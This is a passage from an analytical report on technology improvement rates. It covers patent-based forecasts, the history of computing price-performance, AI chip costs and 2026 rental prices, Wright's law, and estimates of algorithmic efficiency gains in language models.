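| Batteries | 0.070 | 0.121 | 1.7 |
| Combustion engines | 0.057 | 0.124 | 2.2 |
| Permanent magnets | 0.048 | 0.179 | 3.7 |

The estimates separate fast technologies from slow ones fairly well. Nine of the 30 domains have an estimate above 0.3, and all of those but cameras have a measured rate above 0.25. Twelve have an estimate below 0.13, and all of those but genome sequencing have a measured rate below 0.15. The researchers fitted the formula to these same 30 domains, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

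The estimates are much less reliable as measurements of k. They are typically off by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, which is enough to confuse a technology that doubles in performance every four years with one that takes more than seven. The formula also overestimates k for seven of the nine energy technologies, including batteries, engines and solar modules. The slow majority of the 1,757 domains may therefore be improving even more slowly than estimated.

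The patent formula greatly underestimated the improvement rate of genome sequencing. Its estimate of 0.124 would place sequencing with synthetic fibers, but the measured rate up to 2004 was more than twice as high, and Farmer and Lafond found 0.84 in more recent data, almost seven times the estimate. Solar module prices, by contrast, fell at roughly k = 0.17 after 2017, closer to the patent estimate of 0.161 than to the measured long-run rate, although shrinking profit margins account for part of that fall.

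### Software lies beyond the data

The highest published estimate, k = 2.16, is 3.3 times the fastest measured rate, 0.651 for optical telecommunication. The preprint's highest estimate is 3.5 times that rate. The formula gives k = 0.48 at a centrality of 0.65, and only one of the 30 measured domains, electronic computation, has a higher centrality. Only that domain therefore supports estimates above 0.48, and the formula's prediction for it is about three times too high.

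Estimates in this range depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The formula is exponential in X, while Benson and Magee's earlier one was linear in citations. A straight line fitted to k and X for the same 30 domains gives k = 0.61 at X = 0.9, about a quarter of the 2.25 from the exponential formula. The straight line gives negative rates for domains with a centrality below about 0.27, which is a good reason to prefer the exponential. But the data contain almost no evidence about which curve is better for software.

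Even if the exponential is right, the 95% range for the measured rate of a domain with X = 0.9 runs from about 0.4 to 8, assuming normally distributed errors in ln k. The bottom of that range is close to the rate of integrated circuits. The patent application reports that the two versions of the centrality measure account for almost the same share of the variation (63% and 62%) and agree closely for most domains, but that their estimates for one domain differ by 122 percentage points. That difference is almost twice the fastest measured rate.

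It is also unclear which kind of performance a rate of 2.16 would describe. The patent formula doesn't specify a performance metric, but measured values of k can differ by a factor of three or more between metrics. At k = 2.16, performance would grow almost ninefold in a year and 2.4 billion-fold in ten years. No obvious property of information-exchange software, such as its speed, cost or reliability, has improved that much in a decade.

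One possible explanation is that centrality partly measures how widely other fields use a technology. Almost every industry now uses software, so software patents could lie on many citation chains whether or not software is improving quickly. Under the group's theory, however, a domain in such a position would improve faster because it benefits from advances everywhere. Long performance records for a few kinds of software would help decide between the two explanations.

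The researchers also have a commercial interest in the method. MIT News reports that they founded a company, TechNext, to sell forecasts based on it.

The patent estimates are reasonable evidence that software is among the faster-improving technologies, but they are not a sound basis for forecasting that it will improve by 200% a year. The measured rates for computing hardware are a safer starting point.

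## Computing power per dollar

Firms paid clerks to calculate long before anyone built a computer, so economists can trace the price of computing back to the nineteenth century. The specialized chips that train and run AI models have only a few years of price data. The longer record helps forecasters judge whether the chips' recent rate of improvement is unusual and how long it might last.

### From clerks to personal computers

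In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected the price and performance of 253 devices, from hand calculation and the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person working by hand, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He compared early machines by addition time because they could do little but add. For later machines he used formulas that combine speed with memory, and for still later ones, standard test programs.

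Joining different measures into one series could introduce errors that grow over time. As a check, a colleague timed a Dell computer doing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The results implied that the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion in the joined series.

Before 1945, computing hardly got cheaper. In a 1909 test by the Burroughs company, a clerk with an adding machine worked six times as fast as one without, and by the 1930s mechanical calculators had perhaps a tenfold advantage over a skilled clerk. The trend changed in about 1944, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, so his percentages convert directly to k.

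| Period | k (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 | 1.1 years |

The rate has averaged 0.45 since 1945, but it more than tripled from 1975–1985 to 1985–1995. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown before 1985. A forecaster extrapolating the 1975–1985 trend would have expected a ninefold gain over the next ten years, but the actual gain was about 1,700-fold.

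Nordhaus also compared computing with electricity. Relative to wages, the price of electricity fell by 6% a year in the half-century after its introduction, while the price of computing fell by 47% a year in the six decades after the Second World War. Both figures cover a technology's early decades, so age does not explain the difference.

Official statistics show much slower progress. The US government's price index for personal computers fell at k = 0.29 between 1990 and 2004, half of Nordhaus's 0.58 for 1990–2002. One reason is that statisticians priced a computer's components, while Nordhaus priced the calculations it could do. Another is that the rest of the computer was improving more slowly than the processor. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 cost $218, and the Dell machine built around it cost $809. The other $591 paid for the disk drives, ports, case and software.

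The choice of test program also affects the measured growth rate. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew at 0.52 a year on WorldBench, a test based on office software, and at 0.62 on Nordhaus's own measure. Over a decade, that difference in k compounds to a factor of almost three.

### Acceleration over the long run

Several researchers have concluded that computing improves faster than exponentially, with shrinking doubling times. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, plotted 150 machines built since 1900 and estimated that computing power per dollar once took 20 years to rise a thousandfold but took ten by the 1990s, which corresponds to k rising from 0.35 to 0.69.

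*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, which rejected a constant rate for all six of its series, fits a curve that includes the exponential as a special case:

q(t) = [1 + λ(a + bt)]^(1/λ).

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential with k = b. For any other λ, the doubling time changes by 0.693λ years each year. With λ = −0.05, for example, it shrinks by about 13 days a year, so a doubling time of two years would reach zero after 58 years. Performance would then be infinite, which is impossible, so any technology on such a curve must leave it before then.

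Other curves fit the same data about equally well. One joins two exponentials at a break, and another is an exponential whose rate grows exponentially. All three curves nearly coincide over the years with data, then diverge greatly. The two-part curve scored best on five of the six series, but the margins were too small to be decisive. It is also little help in forecasting, because a trend that has changed once could change again.

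How steady the acceleration looks depends partly on the earliest data, which are the weakest. Moravec credits mechanical calculators with a thousandfold gain in speed over hand calculation between 1900 and 1940. If that is right, progress was already fast before electronics and has sped up in stages. Nordhaus finds only a tenfold gain by the 1930s, which implies a single jump in the 1940s, though he warns that his figures before 1945 are crude.

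His rates fall for four decades after 1945 and then rise. The rates for graphics processors and AI chips since 2006 are lower than his rates for 1985–2006. This comparison is loose because he priced whole computers running test programs, but it gives no reason to expect doubling times to keep shrinking.

### Graphics processors and AI chips

A graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once. Engineers developed it to draw images and later found that it suited neural networks. Across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, the operations per second that a dollar bought doubled every 2.46 years (k = 0.28). For the 26 models that machine learning researchers typically used, they doubled every 2.07 years (k = 0.33, 95% interval 0.22 to 0.45). The 57 most powerful models improved more slowly, at k = 0.23.

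These figures give every model in a group the same weight, however few people bought it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, instead added up the computing power of all the units sold of 24 AI chips in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, and divided each quarter's total by what buyers paid, after inflation. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or k = 0.40 (0.31 to 0.51).

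| Technology | Years | k (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors, all models | 2006–2021 | 0.28 | 2.5 years |
| Graphics processors for machine learning | 2006–2021 | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| Integrated circuits (Magee's data) | 1972–2006 | 0.36 | 1.9 years |
| Transistors (Santa Fe data) | 38 annual values | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
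| Solar modules (Santa Fe data) | 34 annual values | 0.10 | 7 years |

AI chips have improved at an ordinary rate for computer hardware, despite the enormous sums companies have recently spent on it. Even the slowest of the three rates is almost three times that of solar modules, and the range for AI chips includes the rates for both integrated circuits and transistors.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points to a similar rate. It reports that in the leading machines, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, while hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Total performance therefore grew about 2.6-fold a year and performance per dollar about 1.35-fold, or k = 0.30. Higher spending accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in total performance.

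The estimate of 0.40 is less solid than its interval suggests, because most of the progress came in one burst. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of AI chips. The estimate also depends on the method. A regression on all 12 quarters gives k = 0.40, but comparing only the first and last quarters, between which performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in 2.75 years, gives k = 0.33.

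Three annual averages also provide only two yearly changes, too few for Farmer and Lafond's error formula to give a finite result. A comparison across chip generations somewhat supports the estimate, although it covers only two chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, according to Epoch AI. The resulting 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over about nine years again gives k = 0.40.

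The average also depends on who buys from whom. Nvidia's customers pay its large profit margin, but Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay little more than manufacturing cost. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much computing power as one spent on Nvidia's GB300. If Google's share of spending increased, measured performance per dollar would rise even without better chips.

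Trade policy can lower the average. Nvidia sold the H20, a weakened chip, to Chinese customers because US export rules barred better ones. The H20 offered about a third as much computing per dollar as the standard H100. Leaving out the H20 would raise the average for the first quarter of 2025 by about 9%.

### Fewer bits per number

A chip represents each number with a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise but lets the chip process more numbers in the same time. Neural networks tolerate low precision well, so chip designers have moved from 32 bits to 16, 8 and even 4. This counts as progress under some measures of computing power but not others.

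Suppose a new chip does 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second and costs the same as its predecessor, which did 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The number of operations per dollar has doubled. Epoch AI multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, which gives 1,600 trillion bit-operations per second for both chips, so by that measure there is no improvement. There is also no improvement in 32-bit performance per dollar if the new chip handles 32-bit numbers no faster.

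The main GPU figures above are for 32-bit operations, so they leave out the circuits designers have added for low-precision work, which Epoch AI's measure includes. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) publishes a similar 32-bit series and notes that modern AI training usually runs at lower precision, so real performance may be higher.

Numerical precision may explain part of the difference between 0.33 and 0.40, but the intervals are wide enough that the two rates could be the same. Among 91 GPUs with data for 16-bit operations, performance per dollar doubled every 2.30 years (k = 0.30). The trend at a fixed precision is therefore about the same for 16 bits as for 32, and switching from 32 bits to 16 adds a further gain.

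That extra gain cannot continue indefinitely, because a number needs at least one bit. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which leaves only two more. If each halving doubles speed, the first three give a total gain of a factor of eight. Spread over ten years, that would add 0.21 to k during those years and nothing afterward.

All these measures use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, but in practice a chip often waits for data from memory or from other chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The growth factor for running agents was therefore about 1.8 times the growth factor for peak speed. If designers keep improving memory and connections this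 quickly, k = 0.40 is too low for anyone whose main cost is running agents, but one year of data cannot establish a trend.

### Rental prices in 2026

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. Each new generation of chips offers more computing per dollar, so the rent for an old chip normally falls. At k = 0.40, the rent would have to fall by about a third each year for the old chip to stay competitive with new ones.

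In 2026 rents rose instead. On September 7 an hour on an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, cost $3.28, up from $2.69 a month earlier. The newer H200 cost $4.56 and the B200, from the Blackwell generation, cost $6.75. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) takes these prices from the trading platform Ornn and links the rise to customers who could not get enough of the newest chips. A 22% rise cancels about six months of progress at k = 0.40.

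The size of the increase is uncertain. An index of the prices customers paid to rent an H100 stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, only 4.6% higher than a month before, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives larger rentals more weight.

The newest chips also became expensive to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that by November 28 the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and the B300 for $10.85. If the B200 figure is comparable with Ornn's September figure, the chip's rent rose 41% in 12 weeks.

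Demand is the most likely cause. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that older chips stay useful because customers can run freely downloadable models on them cheaply.

Supply could not catch up quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the limits on AI chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor.

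### A higher price is not a technical halt

Rents can rise even while engineers keep improving chips. When customers want more computing than is available, they bid up the price of every chip until it approaches what the computing is worth to them, regardless of what the chip cost to make. An H100 rented out around the clock at $3.28 an hour would earn $28,700 in a year. This is more than its 2025 purchase price of about $26,000, though the owner must also pay for a server, a building and electricity.

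Chips kept improving while rents rose. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Computing power per chip therefore rose by about 20% in three months, as Google moved to more powerful designs. Nvidia also began shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. If technical progress had halted, new generations would no longer offer more computing power for the same manufacturing cost.

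Whether a dataset would show the events of 2026 depends on what it tracks. Most Santa Fe series are prices, so a shortage would appear as negative progress. Magee measures memory in transistors per chip, which does not change with price. Epoch AI's series would not show the rise in rents either, because it uses one typical purchase price for most chips and ignores short-term market prices.

Even technologies that improve quickly usually have some years when prices rise. In the Santa Fe data, computer memory has a yearly improvement rate (k) of 0.45 and a volatility of 0.38. If yearly changes follow a normal distribution with those values, the price should rise in about one year in eight.

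In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, such a shock is permanent. That is probably too pessimistic for a shortage, since high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, and the added supply eventually lowers prices. Solar module prices were well above their trend in the early 2000s and later returned to it. A developer who needs chips in 2027 should plan around the market price, but a forecast for 2035 should give more weight to the long-run trend.

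### Wright's law applied to AI chips

Under Wright's law, the boom in AI chips should have sped up progress, and a slump would slow it. Total AI computing capacity can serve as the measure of cumulative production. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). The central estimate gives a growth rate of g = 1.19, more than three times the rate for solar modules.

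Dividing k by g, as Sahal's identity allows while both trends are exponential, gives

w = 0.40/1.19 = 0.33.

Each doubling of cumulative computing capacity therefore goes with a 21% fall in cost per unit of computing, almost the same as the aircraft industry's 20%. AI chips improve faster than airplanes did because their production doubles more often, every seven months. The exponent w is uncertain, however. Nvidia's total capacity has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, and that longer record gives w = 0.48 if k is still 0.40.

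Production has to be measured in computing power rather than chips. The price per chip has gone up, as the comparison of the GB300 with the P100 showed, so a Wright curve for chips would show costs rising with experience.

Growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continues, cumulative capacity will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too. Wright's law then predicts k = 0.31, while the generalized Moore's law still predicts 0.40.

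A sharper slowdown would make the two laws' predictions differ much more. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold as much computing power as 20 million H100s would provide, approximately, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At 3.3-fold annual growth, the equivalent of about 14 million of those H100s was sold in 2025. From those figures, the two laws predict the following gains in performance per dollar by the end of 2030.

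| Production of computing power after 2025 | Wright's law | Generalized Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year | 7.3 times | 7.3 times |
| Yearly production grows 2.5-fold a year | 4.9 times | 7.3 times |
| Yearly production grows 1.5-fold a year | 2.5 times | 7.3 times |
| Yearly production stays at 14 million | 1.7 times | 7.3 times |

If production stays constant, Wright's law gives an improvement rate of k = 0.18 in the first year and 0.03 in the tenth, which is about the rate for electric motors. After ten years, a dollar would buy twice as much computing under Wright's law and 54 times as much under Moore's. If time and experience matter equally, as they did in American wartime production, it would buy about ten times as much.

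If companies held their spending constant instead of their production, production would keep growing because each dollar would buy more computing. Under Wright's law, the extra production would raise the ten-year gain only from 2.0 times to 2.4 times.

The data so far do not support Wright's law. Performance per dollar was nearly flat in 2023, when production grew fastest, and rose rapidly after production growth had slowed. Much of the demand in 2023 came from the success of ChatGPT rather than from cheaper chips, so in principle the boom could help separate cause from effect, as wartime orders did. But Nvidia takes years to design a new generation, so extra experience could not have improved its products within months. Strong demand also let Nvidia keep the H100's price high, and the data on its chips record prices, not production costs.

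AI chips also share factories and production methods with the chips in phones and personal computers, so the semiconductor industry as a whole accumulates much of the experience that makes AI chips cheaper. Cumulative production of transistors grew at 0.58 a year in the Santa Fe data, about half the rate for AI computing capacity (g = 1.19). If that broader experience matters most, the recent boom added less to the improvement of AI chips than the higher rate suggests, and a fall in AI orders would slow that improvement less than the predictions in the Wright's law column suggest.

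## Training the same model with less computation

AI developers can lower the cost of training a model by buying cheaper chips or by finding ways to train it with fewer arithmetic operations. Suppose computing power per dollar improves at k = 0.40 and training efficiency at k = 1.0. The two rates add to 1.40, so the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls each year to about a quarter of what it was the year before. A forecaster can project this combined rate into the future only if efficiency would keep improving at the same rate without larger computers. Recent experiments suggest that much of the efficiency improvement appears only in increasingly large training runs.

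In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls algorithmic progress "software progress" because better training data also reduces the computation a model needs.

### Two ways to estimate it

The direct method compares the training computation of models that reach the same score. Suppose that in 2021 the first model to score 60% on a test took 8 × 10^22 operations to train, and in 2024 another model scored 60% with 1 × 10^22. The computation required fell eightfold in three years, halving each year, so k = 0.69.

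This method requires no theory of how computation affects scores. But few models have both matching scores and a known amount of training computation, and a trend drawn through two or three of them can give absurd results. In Ho's example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. If that reduction repeated every month for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 244 million.

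The other method adds a term for the date to a scaling law, a formula for how performance rises with training computation. Suppose that ten times as much computation raises a score by 20 points, and that a model trained two years after another with the same computation scores 10 points higher. Raising the earlier model's score by 10 points would have taken 3.2 times as much computation (the square root of ten), so k = ln(3.2)/2 = 0.58.

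The second method can use every model with a known score, but its result depends heavily on the estimated effect of computation. If ten times as much computation raised the score by only 10 points, the same two models would imply a tenfold gain and k = 1.15. Computation has grown as methods have improved, so their effects are hard to separate. Forecasters have the same trouble separating the effects of time and cumulative production in Wright's law.

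### Estimates before 2025

In 2013 Katja Grace surveyed algorithmic progress in six areas, including chess and factoring large numbers. She concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. If hardware improved at k = 0.45, Nordhaus's average since 1945, then algorithms improved at about k = 0.2 to 0.45.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown applied the direct method to image recognition in 2020. They found that by 2019, other networks could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, with 44 times less computation. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives the halving time as 16 months, which corresponds to k = 0.52. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a later estimate for image recognition that is much higher, at 0.92.

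The best-known estimate for language models is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho and others fitted a scaling law with a time term to hundreds of models and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (k = 1.04). With updated data, the 95% interval for the yearly reduction in computation is 1.5-fold to 64-fold (k = 0.4 to 4.2).

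That model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that their methods differed, and that ignoring this could make the estimate too high or too low. The true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate. Ho calls this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Removing improvements one at a time

The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Then they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and calculated how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of its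 errors in predicting text.

The gains were small. Changing where the network normalizes its internal values, which keeps them in a stable range, reduced computation the most, by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments changed the result by less than 5%.

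These gains also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much computation, although multiplying the four separate factors gives 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a real Model T because its other parts were not built for that engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

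At this small scale, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced after 2017. Adding estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) brings the total gain to about 76 times. That is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

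### Gains that grow with the training run

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters. For each type they fitted

loss = 1.9 + A C^(−α),

where C is training computation, A is a constant and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern Transformers, 0.089 for Transformers with older components and 0.067 for LSTMs.

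The higher exponent means Transformers gain more from extra computation. To match a Transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. If the Transformer gets ten times as much computation, the LSTM needs 24 times as much to match it, so the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4. In the experiments, this advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. The two kinds of Transformer have nearly the same exponent, so newer components help large models about as much as small ones.

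The researchers also calculated the effect of a second change whose benefit depends on scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more computation to spend most of it on larger models and to increase the training data slowly. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study, led by Jordan Hoffmann, found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following Kaplan's advice wasted little computation on small models, but the waste grew with model size. The researchers ran no new experiment for this part of the estimate, and they assumed that developers had followed Kaplan's advice.

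Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the gains are as follows.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else measured | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The total corresponds to k = 0.74 over the 11 years and is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to better data, minor inventions they did not test, or errors in their extrapolation.

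They also estimate that algorithms improved 22,000-fold over ten years (k = 1.0), compared with 32-fold for hardware under Moore's law (k = 0.35). But for a small laboratory limited to 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold (k = 0.30), which is less than hardware did.

The large totals are much less certain than the small ones. The LSTM experiments used no more than about 10^17 operations, so the figure for 2023 extends a fitted line across five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves kept fixed at 10^16 operations, the total would change from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860 (k = 0.56 to 0.95). LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few have done the same for LSTMs.

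### Newer estimates from benchmark scores

Most benchmarks become too easy within a couple of years, so a long record has to join several together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = s ln C + b,

where s is the effect of computation and b is the quality of a model's methods. To estimate s, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

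k = 0.297/0.168 = 1.77,

or about a sixfold gain each year. The three families separately imply gains of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to 50-fold. Following the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones gives ninefold, or k = 2.2. The formula keeps s constant as methods improve, whereas the LSTM experiments indicate that a better design can raise it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem but did not have enough data to test for it.

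Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, partly addressed Whitfill's objection by estimating a separate efficiency level for each major developer. They used 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by all developers reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That gives a k of about 1.2, measured between the midpoints of their first and last periods. On a mathematics test the factor was 11, or a k of about 1.5.

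The same data give a much higher rate by the direct method. Among major developers, the smallest amount of computation that achieved a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in little more than two years, so k was at least 1.8. With small developers included, the drop is 8,000-fold. The direct method picks out the most efficient model at each date, and even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. Part of the 50-fold drop therefore reflects unusually efficient models rather than progress that every developer shared.

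Ho's best guess in 2026 is a tenfold gain each year, or k = 2.3, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. It includes post-training, which earlier estimates mostly leave out. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Ho admits that the number depends partly on mood. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives a lower range of twofold to sixfold, or k = 0.7 to 1.8.

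A tenfold yearly gain is hard to explain by changes in the models' design. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Both are Transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences in their design could explain so large a gain.

### Better data

One likely explanation is that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but noted signs that new model designs and optimizers were starting to contribute more. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages, but now they select pages carefully, pay experts to write material and have AI models generate more.

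Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by pairing public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text datasets from the same years. They trained models from scratch on each pair with up to 10^19 operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 (k = 0.41) and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7 (k = 0.22).

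Together, the newest data and the newest recipe raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years (k = 0.45). Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold and so overstates progress, as it did in Gundlach and colleagues' tests of components.

Patel and Han warn that careful selection of data may help small models most, since a large model has room to learn from poor data too. But their runs were too small to show the value of inventions that keep very large runs stable, and they left out AI-generated data. Their rate of 0.45 is good evidence about small models but could be too high or too low for the largest ones.

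Some data-driven gains also leave out part of the computation. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation, an apparent gain of more than 30 times that does not count the computation used for the teacher. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce a good model, but it cannot by itself reduce the computation needed to train the first model to reach a new level of ability. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason.

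### Steady progress or a few jumps

Forecasters usually treat algorithmic progress as a steady exponential. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies it by growth in hardware performance and spending to get a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year (k = 1.39). He said every leading company was continually making discoveries, many of which improved efficiency about 1.2 times, some 2 times and a few 10 times. Together, such discoveries could produce fairly smooth progress even if they were individually irregular.

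Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that any such exponential exists. Byrnes imagines that developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and change nothing else until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, the usual methods would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms that nobody had made. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold improvement, or k of at most about 0.3.

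Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with their fitted curves. If developers keep the design of a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer fixed and train ever larger versions, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year (k = 0.49) compared with an LSTM, solely because training runs get larger. Its efficiency does not grow at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Researchers who estimate k therefore need to specify the older method they compare against.

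Byrnes also suspects that Amodei counts some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, but the connections between them become a bottleneck and each chip does less useful work. Engineers then fix the bottleneck and restore each chip's original speed. They might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but the company has only obtained the extra computing power it paid for.

To check these arguments, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73. This 600-fold drop in seven years, which includes hardware gains, gives k = 0.91. Byrnes offers one plausible breakdown, with factors of 6 for hardware, 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. On those numbers, everything except hardware improved at k = 0.66, and learning methods alone at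 0.23.

For language-model architectures, the evidence suggests that progress came in a few jumps. The Transformer accounts for most of the gain that anyone has traced to a specific invention, and its benefits arrived over many years as computing budgets grew. Progress may be steadier in other areas. Grace found mostly gradual improvement on a scale of years, and data selection seems to advance through many small steps. Ho also points out that capabilities kept rising in the year before the essay, when training computation grew little. Better data can explain that more easily than scale dependence can.

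Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models gave a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. This gain from post-training looks like another jump, but nobody has yet measured how it varies with scale.

### Whether the rate depends on growing computation

If large training runs create part of the measured gain, projecting that gain also requires forecasting computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the gain with and without growth in computation, using what appears to be an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. With training computation growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold and doubled every 7 months (k = 1.19). With computation fixed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold and doubled every 13 months (k = 0.64).

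Even the lower rate is a poor guide to progress under fixed computing budgets, because nearly all of it comes from the switch to Transformers. Without that switch and the rebalancing of model size against data, Gundlach and colleagues' total gain is 2.6 times in 11 years, or k = 0.09. Patel and Han's rate of 0.45 also holds computation fixed and starts after the Transformer's introduction, but it includes gains from better data. Based on these two figures, the rate would probably be between about 0.1 and 0.5 if training runs stopped growing.

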